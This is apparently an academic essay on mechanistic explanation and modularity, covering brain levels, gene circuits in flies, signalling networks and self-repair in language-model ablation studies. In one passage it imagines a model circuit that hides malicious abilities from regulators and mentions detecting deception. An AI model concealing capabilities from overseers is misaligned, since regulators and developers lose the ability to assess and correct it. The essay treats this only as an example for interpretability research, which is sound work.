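As Dewhurst and Isaac acknowledge, the example works only if ephaptic coupling contributes to normal computation in the brain, and scientists still dispute how much it does. In trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder that causes severe facial pain, it does harm by letting neurons that have lost their insulation disturb one another. If it did only harm, a realist could treat it as a separate phenomenon with its own hierarchy. The evidence for a normal role includes a 2019 experiment by Chiang and colleagues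 on tissue from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Slow waves of activity still spread after they cut the tissue so that chemical synapses could not carry the signal. This is good evidence that a field can pass activity along, though cut tissue differs considerably from a working brain.

Other apparent counterexamples fail because they mix two phenomena. During some brain operations the patient stays awake, and the surgeon talks to him to check that she isn't damaging his speech. The two brains seem to be on the same level in the conversation but on different levels in the operation. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that the conversation tests the patient's normal speech, while a slip of the scalpel disrupts it, so the two influences don't belong to one functional analysis. They think synapses and fields do belong to a single analysis, because both can help produce the same pattern of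 firing.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that neurons make up the field. Physicists ordinarily say that moving charges produce a field, not that the field consists of them. If the neurons cause the field, then A affects the field and the field affects B, all on one level, and no hierarchies cross. Dewhurst and Isaac describe the field as both generated and constituted by the neurons, but their argument works only if the neurons constitute it.

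Even if the example succeeds, it challenges the division into levels more than the boundaries. Both hierarchies contain the same neurons with the same membranes. Dewhurst and Isaac also point out that which things affect which is the same in both, if one follows the chains of causes and parts all the way through. The hierarchies differ in whether A is placed on B's level or on the one below.

That leaves room for a weaker realism about causes and about which things are parts of which. Mechanists usually want more, because they think a mechanism is more than a collection of causes. Dewhurst and Isaac suggest that such a mechanist could look for a principled way to rank crossing hierarchies, or for a looser rule connecting parts and causes. They have no looser rule to offer, and they doubt that restricting the present rule to direct relations would be enough. Someone could also accept mechanistic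 explanations as true while denying that mechanisms are a distinct class of structures in the world.

### The search for one true decomposition of a network

Researchers who study trained neural networks have begun to have similar arguments. Many of them work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the mechanisms inside it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of a third workshop on the field to encourage debate between its pragmatic and ambitious approaches (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

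Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". They find this assumption in researchers' references to "ground truth network features" and in the metaphor of carving a network at its joints. They think it also affects how people interpret feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Researchers often conclude from splitting that they haven't yet found the true units, but this follows only if there is a single true set to find.

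Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of a system for different aims, and that these models may draw boundaries that cut across one another. One division might help someone control a network's outputs, and another might help detect deception. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "unique" real structure. The word "unique", which appears in the revised version of their paper, is important because a network could have several real structures, and a division that supports reliable interventions presumably matches at least one of them.

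In a discussion of ethics, Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits in a model. One hides malicious abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information, so a researcher who wants to know how models withhold things might group them as one mechanism. A developer deciding which behaviour to remove would have to keep them apart. Although the grouping depends on the purpose, whether the circuits share components is independent of it. The developer needs to know whether they do, because removing a shared component could damage all three.

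Some of the support Williams and colleagues offer for pluralism is weaker than they suggest. They point out that life scientists study everything from ecosystems to molecules and that no level is more real than the others. But these levels can nest. A biologist who turns from a neuron to the channels in its membrane is looking more closely at one division, which is compatible with a single true hierarchy. Similarly, when a punctuation direction splits into directions for commas and full stops, the new directions nest within the old one if they only divide up the cases it covered. The more interesting kind of pluralism needs divisions that cross, as the lever and the calcium store do. Researchers could look for such divisions by checking whether each direction on a longer list falls within one direction on a shorter list or overlaps several.

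Dividing a network differently for each purpose may also leave the whole unexplained. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the divide-and-conquer strategy common in research on explaining AI fails to show how trained systems work as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. A developer with a good division for each of ten tasks might still have little idea what the network would do on an eleventh.

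### From our question to our answer

Choosing the question doesn't let us choose the answer, as the history of the heart shows. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, which then left through the lungs. He therefore took the wall down the middle of the heart to be a filter that let some blood through. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and gave its muscles a different role. Both men started from a view of what the heart does and looked for parts to match, as Kauffman would expect. But the wall of a healthy adult heart doesn't let blood through, whatever we take the heart's function to be.

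Most perspectivists can accept this, since they agree that the world limits which divisions will work. But the limits are tighter than the phrase "many divisions" suggests. Consider again the twenty nodes in two separate groups of ten. There are 92,378 ways to split them into two tens. If we start from the true groups and swap k nodes from each, the description has this many exceptions:

exceptions = 4 × k × (10 − k)

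Swapping one node from each group still leaves a description shorter than the plain list, and there are 100 ways to do it. Swapping two from each gives 64 exceptions, but the description is no longer shorter once there are about 56, and larger swaps do worse. So only 101 of the 92,378 splits, about one in 900, give a shorter description, and 100 of those differ slightly from the true groups.

A realist can explain that so few splits are useful because the nodes really are in two groups. A perspectivist who accepts the network's causal structure can give the same explanation, but then she is no longer relying on anyone's purpose.

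*Building a Rosetta stone for reductionism and telism* raises the same problem with organs, namely how we can tell that the heart is an organ but the heart plus 20% of the lungs is not. One clue is that a good boundary keeps proving useful for purposes nobody had in mind when drawing it. Anatomists marked off the heart long before Harvey, who used much the same boundary to explain the circulation, and surgeons now use it to transplant hearts. Surgeons sometimes transplant the heart and lungs together, but not the heart with a fifth of the lungs. If purposes alone made the boundary good, it would be odd for it to keep suiting new ones.

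This reuse suggests that something about the heart makes its boundary a good one, but a realist still has to say what. Franklin-Hall describes the mechanists' principles about causation, parts and explanatory levels as promissory notes.

### Different questions and rival answers

Much of the evidence for perspectivism comes from divisions that answer different questions. The lever and the calcium store don't compete, and both help explain why losing too much bone mineral makes a leg more likely to break. The researchers studying cells 50 and 53 don't compete either. Such cases show that one system can have several good divisions, which a realist has no reason to deny. Galen and Harvey, by contrast, gave rival answers about how blood moves through the heart, and Galen's was wrong.

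Perspectivists who want to show that the answer also depends on us need two true divisions that answer the same question equally well. Franklin-Hall's example of dividing a neuron into channels or into quarters comes closest, since both models truly describe how the neuron passes on a signal. A realist might reply that the channel model is better because it also predicts that a toxin that blocks sodium channels will stop the neuron from firing, which the quarter-neuron model doesn't predict because it doesn't include channels. The perspectivist can answer that the toxin's effect is a further question, which someone interested only in the normal signal never asked.

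Realists and perspectivists can both win this argument too easily. A realist can always narrow the question until only one division fits. For example, "How do ion channels make the neuron release its messengers?" requires an answer about channels, but only because the question already mentions them. A perspectivist can call any disagreement a difference of purpose, even when one side has made a mistake. A fair test would state the phenomenon and the standard for a good answer without naming any parts, then check how many divisions meet that standard. Researchers can try this on a small trained network, where they can search through many possible circuits for the same behaviour.

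## Systems said to have no modules

Realists and perspectivists disagree about how many good divisions a system has, but both expect dividing it to help explain what it does. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) use cases from the brain to argue that this isn't true of some systems. If they are right, some boundaries around mechanisms don't match real modules because the system has no modules.

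### The argument from the brain

They were criticizing philosophers, including Craver and Bechtel, who had argued that biology has no real alternative to mechanistic explanation. On that view, even equations that describe how a system changes over time explain nothing unless a mechanism underlies them.

In reply, Silberstein and Chemero define mechanistic explanation by two procedures: decomposition, which divides a system into parts with their own roles, and localisation, which ties each role to a definite place. They argue that systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of neurons work together, contains explanations that violate both. They conclude that mechanists must either stretch their account to cover these explanations or admit that it has counterexamples. According to *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, however, much of neuroscience treats the brain as nearly decomposable.

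One of their cases is the "connectivity disorder", a label they apply to schizophrenia and autism. A connectivity explanation treats brain regions as nodes in a network and attributes the disorder to the overall pattern of links rather than to a fault in one region. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston describes two measures that philosophers on this side of the debate rely on. Characteristic path length is the average number of steps between two nodes. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same node are also linked to each other.

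A toy network shows why these measures might matter. Suppose twenty regions form a ring and each connects to the two nearest regions on either side. The average path between two regions is about 2.9 steps, and half of the possible links between a region's neighbours exist, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.50. Adding two long links that cross the ring at right angles to each other shortens the average path to about 2.3 steps but lowers the clustering coefficient only to 0.46. Signals can now travel faster between many pairs of regions that gained no link, although nothing inside any region has changed. If a disorder consisted of losing those two links, examining the regions one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

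This supports the claim that the cause of a disorder need not lie in any region. It gives weaker support to the claim that decomposition fails, because a researcher has to divide the brain into regions before she can count the steps between them, and a different division would give different counts. In the toy network, she could also identify the two links and restore them, so the explanation still refers to particular parts. The case against decomposition would be much stronger if the change in path length came from slight differences in thousands of links, because no short list of parts would then account for it.

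### Parts whose roles depend on the rest

Burnston thinks arguments like this one refute only a crude form of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist specifies what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then explains the whole by combining these fixed roles. A muscle fibre that moves a hand can be described this way. It needs a nerve to signal it and a hand to move, but changes in these conditions affect only whether it can do its job, not what that job is.

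Burnston agrees that atomism fails when a part's role changes with its surroundings, the timing of its interactions or the shape of the network. He instead recommends contextualism, the view that a part may have different roles in different contexts. On this view, other parts may help determine which role it has, but researchers can still say what each part contributes within any one context.

This reply achieves less as the number of contexts grows. If a group of neurons has one role during sleep and another during waking, two descriptions cover it. If its role depends on whether each of ten other groups is active, there are 1,024 contexts to describe. If every group in the brain were like that, a contextualist decomposition might be no shorter than a list of everything the brain does in each of its states. Contextualism shows that a system can be decomposed even if its parts change roles,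 but it doesn't guarantee that the decomposition will be useful.

Mechanists can also point out that the less demanding definition of a mechanism, introduced in the first section, doesn't require separable parts and allows a component to be spread over a wide area. Many mechanists also see dynamical equations as a way to describe how known parts interact. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example is the daily rhythm of cells, in which certain proteins suppress the genes that produce them, so the protein levels rise and fall about once a day. No molecule in this loop keeps time by itself. Researchers first identified the molecules, then needed equations to work out how the loop would behave.

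A later paper, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, poses a dilemma for mechanists who reply in this way. If they keep localisation and decomposition as requirements, their philosophy is false of many complex systems. If they drop the requirements, it becomes hard to say how a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal or dynamical one. The mechanists' view was distinctive because it held that parts make up the whole or, as *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* puts it, that the parts and their relationships simply are the mechanism.

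The replies widen the word "mechanism" without making it trivial. A curve that rises and falls every 24 hours might predict a cell's rhythm quite well without representing anything in the cell. The model of the feedback loop also predicts the effect of deleting one of the genes. Even in the wider sense, only this model is mechanistic, because its variables stand for parts that a researcher can alter. However, a mechanist who accepts the wider sense has given up the assumption that each part has its own role. She can say that every system in this debate has a mechanism, but not that the boundaries inside it enclose modules.

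### Two patterns from two genes

Small gene circuits make it easier to see what a system without modules would be like. A gene circuit is a set of genes that switch one another on or off through the proteins they make. In *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) searched by computer for two-gene circuits that could produce either of two patterns in a row of 33 cells.

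In lateral induction, an active cell activates its neighbours, which activate theirs, until the whole row is active. In lateral inhibition, cells suppress their neighbours, so active and inactive cells alternate. Animals use both. In the chick's inner ear, for example, lateral induction creates a patch of similar cells, and lateral inhibition later turns the patch into a mosaic of different cell types.

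One gene in each circuit could signal to neighbouring cells, and the other acted only inside its own cell. This allows six links, each of which can activate, repress or be absent, and gives 1,200 distinct wiring diagrams. Jiménez and colleagues tried ten million random sets of strengths and other settings for each diagram. They found 584 diagrams that could produce induction and 632 that could produce inhibition. Of these, 258 could produce either, depending on the settings.

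They then applied a stricter test, in which a circuit had to switch patterns when they changed only the background activity of one gene and kept all links and their strengths fixed. Such a change could represent the difference between two tissues. Seventy-two diagrams passed. Both patterns in these circuits depend on both genes, so none of them has one set of genes for induction and another for inhibition.

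Some of the successful circuits are still fairly easy to take apart. Jiménez and colleagues call them hybrids, because each contains two simpler circuits that could produce one pattern apiece. In the hybrid they analysed most closely, they plotted the level at which a cell's signalling gene settles against the level in its neighbour. The curve rises and then falls, and the two simpler circuits account for its two halves. Where it rises, a more active neighbour makes the cell more active, so the two come to match, as induction requires. Where it falls, a more active neighbour makes the cell less active, so the two come to differ, as inhibition requires. Changing the background activity shifts the cells from one half of the curve to the other.

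Other successful circuits, which the researchers call emergent, can't be divided in this way. One is a simple inhibition circuit with two extra links. It produces inhibition just as the simple circuit does, but no subset of its links can produce induction.

The emergent circuit also produces induction differently. In the simple induction circuits, a cell rests in a stable inactive state until a neighbour's signal removes that state, and the cell then moves to the active one. In the emergent circuit, the state the cells are heading towards keeps moving, and they follow it until all of them are active. No simple induction circuit behaves this way, so one can't find an induction module in the emergent circuit by looking at either its links or how its activity changes over time.

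A mechanist can still explain the emergent circuit by naming its two genes, listing the links between them and following the activity over time, much as Jiménez and colleagues did. But she can't identify one part of the circuit as responsible for induction. A system can therefore have parts and a mechanism without having a module for each thing it does.

The search can't show how common such systems are, because the researchers looked only for circuits in which both patterns depend on both genes, which excludes circuits with separate parts for separate functions. A circuit of two genes also has little room for separate parts. The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrids in simulation, so fragility is no reason to doubt that organisms have them, but the simulations don't show that any do.

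### The gap genes of the fruit fly

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, looked for modules in the gap gene network of fruit fly embryos. Gap genes mark out broad regions of the body before its segments form. The four that are active in the trunk, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, are too few and too densely linked to sort into clusters. Yet the network behaves differently along the trunk. Towards the front, the edges of the regions where each gene is active stay still, while towards the back they drift forwards.

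The researchers used a model that they and others had fitted to measured protein levels in embryos. For each gene, at each position along the body, the model has an equation of this form:

rate of change of protein = R × f(u) − λ × amount of protein

Here R is the maximum rate of production, λ is the rate of decay, and f rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. The variable u is a weighted sum of the amounts of the regulating proteins, plus a constant, like the total inside an artificial neuron. A negative weight means that one gene represses another.

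Verd and colleagues deleted one gene at a time from the model, at the start of the last stage before the embryo begins to fold, and measured how far the other proteins departed from their usual course. At each position, deleting one of the genes had little effect, but which gene depended on the position. The table gives positions as a percentage of the distance from the front of the embryo to the back.

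| Position | Gene the model can lose | Genes in the remaining subcircuit | Edges of the active regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Still |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Still in front of 52%, drifting behind it |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Drifting |

Any two of these subcircuits share two genes, and *Krüppel* belongs to all three. All three have the same pattern of links and differ only in which genes occupy it and how strong the links are. The researchers call them dynamical modules, meaning connected groups of genes that produce a recognisable behaviour and may share members.

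The finding is less surprising given that no position in the embryo uses more than three of the four genes during this stage. The subcircuit for the middle of the trunk leaves out *giant*, so it explains how the three active genes behave there but not why *giant* stays off. Part of the reason is that *Krüppel* and *giant* strongly repress each other.

The subcircuits also don't match the full model everywhere. The rear one fails behind 63%, where an edge that should drift forwards stays still, so Verd and colleagues claim to have found modules only between 35% and 63%. Behind 52%, the subcircuits get nearly the right result, but in a partly different way. In the full model, the protein levels spiral in towards a resting point, whereas in the subcircuits they follow almost the same curved path mostly because the resting point moves.

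Changing a link that two subcircuits share gives better evidence that the subcircuits are real modules. *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* in both the front and the middle subcircuits, though very weakly in the fruit fly. When the researchers strengthened this link in the middle subcircuit, the point where the edges begin to drift moved forwards, and eventually the whole subcircuit produced drifting edges. The front subcircuit kept producing stationary edges however strong they made the link, and changed only when they also altered a second link.

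The result may help to explain a difference between species. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the drifting begins further forward than in the fruit fly, at about 40% instead of 52%. Bicoid, a protein that the mother's genes supply and that is most concentrated at the front, is an obvious candidate but probably can't explain the difference alone. The scuttle fly probably has Bicoid over a larger area, and in the model more Bicoid moves the starting point backwards. There is independent evidence that *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly in the scuttle fly, which fits the model's prediction. This isn't a direct test, because the researchers made their changes in a model of the fruit fly, not in embryos, and had no scuttle fly model good enough for comparison.

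These subcircuits fail one of the stronger requirements for a module, that someone could alter one part and leave the others working by the same rules. Strengthening *Krüppel*'s effect on *hunchback* in the middle subcircuit also strengthens it in the other, because both contain the same two genes and the same link. But the change affects the behaviour of one much more than the other, so their behaviour is fairly independent even though they share parts.

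### Modules in the dynamics but not in the wiring

The gap genes show that a system can lack modules in its wiring and still have them in its dynamics. One reason this can happen is that the same wiring can produce many different functions. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, studied simple models of three-gene circuits with 104 possible wirings. Each of the 64 functions they considered was possible with at least 60% of the wirings, and eight were possible with all of them. Failing to find clusters in such a wiring diagram is therefore little reason to conclude that the circuit has no functional divisions.

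Verd and colleagues say that dynamical modularity is a matter of degree, and the edges of their three subcircuits again depend on a cut-off, below which an effect counts as negligible. The change at 52% is much sharper. In front of it, the protein levels can settle into more than one resting state, and behind it there is only one, so no one has to choose a cut-off. But this line runs through the middle subcircuit. Dividing the embryo by the genes it needs therefore gives different boundaries from dividing it by the kind of behaviour those genes produce, much as Wimsatt found when he compared maps of an adult fly.

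Dynamical modules don't always have separate roles, either. Verd and colleagues mention research on the cress *Arabidopsis*, where overlapping modules in the network that patterns the plant's surface each reproduce the whole network's behaviour. The modules seem to act as backups for one another.

These studies partly support Silberstein and Chemero. The emergent gene circuit is the kind of system they describe, because one of its functions belongs to the whole circuit and not to any smaller part. But the gap genes show that dense connections don't rule out modules that only a study of the dynamics would reveal. To find out which of these systems a brain region resembles, researchers would need a model of its dynamics as well as a map of its connections. Verd and colleagues say that few biological systems have a good enough model. Recurrent neural networks, which are artificial networks that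 feed their own activity back into themselves, are easier to study because researchers have all their equations. In some of them, the same neurons can serve several tasks through different subspaces.

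## Holding the rest of the system fixed

Verd and colleagues could follow all four gap genes at once because they had a model of the whole network. Researchers without such a model usually start by studying one part while its other inputs stay constant, then do the same for the next part and combine the results. This cruder approximation gives good answers if the parts affect one another weakly, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether they do.

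### A starting assumption that can fail

Silberstein and Chemero criticise decomposition and localisation as requirements on explanation. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson had treated them only as assumptions that scientists start with and later revise. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) describes how such research usually proceeds. Scientists often begin by attributing a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. Such a simple account is useful partly because new evidence can easily show where it is wrong. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Accounts like his assume that each component passes its results forward to the next, but researchers often find later that components further along also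 affect earlier ones. Bechtel and Richardson call a model with such feedback an integrated system.

Bechtel writes that the components of an integrated system have only "first-order independence". Researchers can say what each one does, but they accept that the others modulate it. His example is a 1991 map of the macaque's visual system by Felleman and Van Essen. The map has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Yet recordings from single cells suggest that different regions process colour, shape and movement.

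Wimsatt, who proposed the test of robustness, gave a reason in 1980 to doubt that research always corrects its first assumptions. A researcher who wants to explain a system by its parts has to simplify something, and she will usually simplify the environment first because she is more interested in the parts. But if she keeps the environment constant, she can't discover that the system's behaviour depends on it. She will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the behaviour is due to the parts. Suppose a plant breeder compares two kinds of wheat in a well-watered greenhouse, and one yields more. The other might yield more in a dry field, but repeating the greenhouse experiment would only confirm the first result.

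Bechtel and Richardson's starting assumptions get corrected only if researchers collect evidence that could count against them, and to do that they have to let the rest of the system vary at some point.

### One part with the other fixed and free

A small example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose two parts of a system have activities x and y, and each affects the other:

x = a + p × y

y = b + q × x

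Here a and b are inputs from outside, p is the strength of y's effect on x, and q is the strength of x's effect on y. To study the first part alone, we hold y fixed and raise a by 1, which raises x by 1.

If we leave y free, the change in x changes y by q, which changes x by a further pq, and so on around the loop. As long as pq is between −1 and 1, these changes in x add up to a definite total:

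1 + pq + (pq)² + … = 1 / (1 − pq)

| p | q | Rise in x with y fixed | Rise in x with y free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5.26 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |

The error from holding y fixed, as a share of the actual rise, is pq. It is 0.25% in the first row and 81% in the fourth. Because the error depends on the whole loop, a strong link in one direction causes little error if the link back is weak, as in the second row.

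In the last row, the feedback opposes the change, as in James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which Bechtel discusses. As the flywheel spins faster, two weighted arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the wheel again. If someone wedged the valve in place to study the flywheel alone, its speed would change much more with the load than it does in the working engine. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had used the governor as a model of a system without separate parts for separate tasks. Bechtel replies that the valve, the wheel and the arms plainly do different jobs. He seems right, but someone who knows each part's job still can't predict how steady the engine will be without considering how the parts affect one another when connected.

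Holding y fixed is safe when pq is close to zero, when something else keeps y steady, or over a period too short for y to respond, which is when Simon and Ando's result allows us to ignore the other parts. But many weak loops can add up. If x were linked to 100 parts like y, each with p and q at 0.05, a unit rise in a would raise x by 1.33, even though any one of those parts alone would make almost no difference.

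The answer with y fixed is still correct about the direct effect of a on x, but it is a mistake to assume that the working system will show the same effect.

### Recovering direct effects from a system left free

A biologist often can't hold the rest of a cell fixed. If she inhibits one protein, the effects spread, and many other proteins have changed by the time she takes a measurement. In *Untangling the wires*, Kholodenko, Kiyatkin and colleagues (2002) proposed a way around this, now called modular response analysis. The biologist lets everything vary, disturbs the network in several places, measures the state the whole network settles into each time, and uses the results to calculate the direct effects.

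In the two-part system, let p be 0.5 and q be 0.4, and suppose she raises b by 1, which directly affects only y. Once the system settles, y has risen by 1.25 and x by 0.625. All of the change in x must have come through y, so dividing 0.625 by 1.25 gives the direct effect of y on x, which is 0.5. Raising a instead gives q in the same way, so she can find both direct effects without holding anything fixed.

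Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity*, give the general form for N modules. For each module i and each disturbance j that does not directly affect it:

rᵢ₁R₁ⱼ + rᵢ₂R₂ⱼ + … + rᵢₙRₙⱼ = 0, with rᵢᵢ = −1 and n = N

Each R is a measured response of the whole network, and each r is a direct effect to be calculated, both expressed as proportional changes. Finding all the direct effects on one module takes N − 1 separate disturbances. The biologist needs to measure only one output from each module and does not need to know its internal workings.

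Biologists still use the method. *Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development* reports applying it to three genes in the roundworm *C. elegans* after the researchers' measurements had cast doubt on the published network. The direct effects the method recovers may hold only under the conditions of the experiment. In *Untangling the signalling wires*, Kholodenko discusses work on a chain of three signalling proteins, RAF, MEK and ERK, in which the feedback links differed depending on which of two growth factors had activated the chain.

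The method also requires what Lill and colleagues call module insulation, meaning that a disturbance aimed at one module must not directly affect the module whose inputs the biologist is working out. Suppose her treatment raises b by 1 but also, without her knowledge, lowers a by 0.8. Then y rises by 0.85 and x falls by 0.375, so she calculates a direct effect of −0.44 and concludes that y suppresses x, when y activates x.

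### Modules that change when something is connected

A module's insulation can fail because connecting something downstream changes the module's behaviour. Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008), in *Modular cell biology*, call this change retroactivity. They compare it to connecting a second water tank to the outlet pipe of a first. The water in the second tank pushes back, which changes the pressure at the first tank's outlet. The change is small if the connecting pipe is narrow compared with the second tank's own outlet.

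In cells, a module's output is often a molecule that the receiver has to bind. Del Vecchio and colleagues examine transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off by binding to DNA. Retroactivity is large when the binding sites roughly match or outnumber the protein molecules, or when the sites bind the protein tightly.

Suppose a cell makes a protein at a steady rate and only the free copies decay. If we add binding sites for the protein, the system settles at the same number of free copies but takes longer to get there. If there are 40 sites, and half are occupied when there are 10 free copies, then around that level each extra free copy comes with one extra bound copy. The cell has to make two copies to gain one free one, so the free protein responds half as fast. With four such sites, it responds only about 9% more slowly. A biologist who had studied the module without the binding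 sites would predict its resting level correctly but overestimate how quickly it responds. That error would matter if the module were a clock, one of the cases Del Vecchio and colleagues consider.

As a remedy, they also describe placing an insulating device, modelled on electronic amplifiers, between the two modules. One candidate is a cycle, common in cells, in which enzymes rapidly add phosphate groups to a protein and remove them. *Modularity in Signaling Systems* cites experiments on purified proteins and living cells as evidence that signalling modules change when connected, but can be tuned to change much less. Partly for this reason, *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* proposes calling biological systems "quasi-modular".

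Lill and colleagues describe an experiment in which Prabakaran and colleagues encountered retroactivity. The experimenters mixed purified MEK and ERK with the enzymes that act on them, so they knew which proteins regulated which. Active MEK adds a phosphate to ERK, another enzyme removes it, and ERK does not regulate MEK. Yet in modular response analysis, ERK seemed to activate MEK when they varied the total amount of ERK, and to inhibit MEK when they varied the enzyme that removes the phosphate.

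MEK has to bind ERK to modify it, and the bound pair belongs to both modules. Adding more of the enzyme that removes phosphate from ERK leaves more ERK unmodified, and this unmodified ERK ties up active MEK. In the model, bound MEK can't be switched off, so total active MEK rises while modified ERK falls, which looks like inhibition. Lill and colleagues accept this inhibition as a real retroactive effect. But adding more ERK directly raises both total active MEK and modified ERK, which breaks the insulation condition, so the apparent activation is not real.

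In their model, disturbances that respected the condition all led to the same wiring. They could also make some of the others usable by measuring the bound pairs and counting a suitable share of them towards each module's output. In effect, this moves the boundary between the modules until a disturbance on one side no longer directly affects the other. They acknowledge that this method doesn't work for every network.

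### Self-repair in language models

In a neural network, a researcher can hold everything else fixed. She runs the network once, stores every activation, then changes one component and forces the others to keep their stored values. The change in the output is the component's direct effect. If she lets the later components respond, she measures its total effect instead.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct effect of attention layers with the effect of removing them, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts. They expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect suggested, since later layers might also have relied on it. For most layers, it did less. After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the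 leading answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

A direct effect of 1 therefore shrank to a total effect of about 0.3. The removed layer affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the indirect effect partly cancels the direct one. This doesn't involve a loop like the one between x and y, because a transformer's later layers can't affect its earlier ones while it predicts a word.

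Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair when they removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the original loss. They estimated that perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the model's running total before the output. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. This step has some of the effect of a backup part, though it would not normally be called one. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair as a whole has one clear mechanism.

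Self-repair can mislead researchers about two sets of components at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. Removing all three lowers the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. The main heads therefore look dispensable, and the backups look irrelevant because they do little while the main heads are working. Removing both sets together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

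Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model may not distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that never matters. They therefore measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

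They also removed the main heads while fixing the other heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model. This time the gap between the names fell sharply. In this case, holding those heads fixed revealed damage that had been hidden when they were free to change.

### Fixed at what value?

To hold a component fixed, a researcher has to choose a value for it. In the equations for x and y, a unit rise in a raises x by 1 whatever value y is fixed at, but only because the effects of a and y on x add. If the rule were x = a × y, a unit rise in a would raise x by 2 with y fixed at 2, and by 0 with y fixed at 0. Neural networks contain many effects that multiply like this. For example, an attention head multiplies the information at each position by a proportion that depends on the text.

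*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Some researchers instead use the constant that does the least damage.

The choice of replacement values can change a study's conclusions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the circuit for completing names scored lower when researchers replaced everything outside it with values from other prompts than when they used averages. Gao and colleagues concede in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that averages are the easier test. If a component doesn't matter, any value it normally takes should work equally well as a replacement, and using the average tests only one value. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zero could raise the score of the right answer on words where the head had been helping,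 because of the rescaling step.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded alike, and asked which were true. If a neuron has one value on a statement and another on its partner, then replacing the first value with v gives this dose:

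dose = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (value on the partner − value on the statement)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is then a different experiment on each statement. On the true statement, it is a dose of −2, which pushes the activity past its value for "false" rather than removing the signal. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal already there.

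Ahmad and colleagues then changed the dose given to the one or two neurons that mattered most in each model and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution rose or fell reliably with the dose, roughly in a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. Of the 68 slopes, 52 were negative, meaning that the component helps more, or hinders less, as the main signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such a component was counteracting the main neuron all along, and that it can look like a backup turning on because removing the neuron takes away the signal it was counteracting. On this account, self-repair does not violate Hausman and Woodward's modularity condition, since the later components follow the same rules before and after the intervention.

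This can also explain a backup that seems dormant. A component with a baseline of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes nothing at its normal dose of 1, but contributes 2 when the dose falls to zero.

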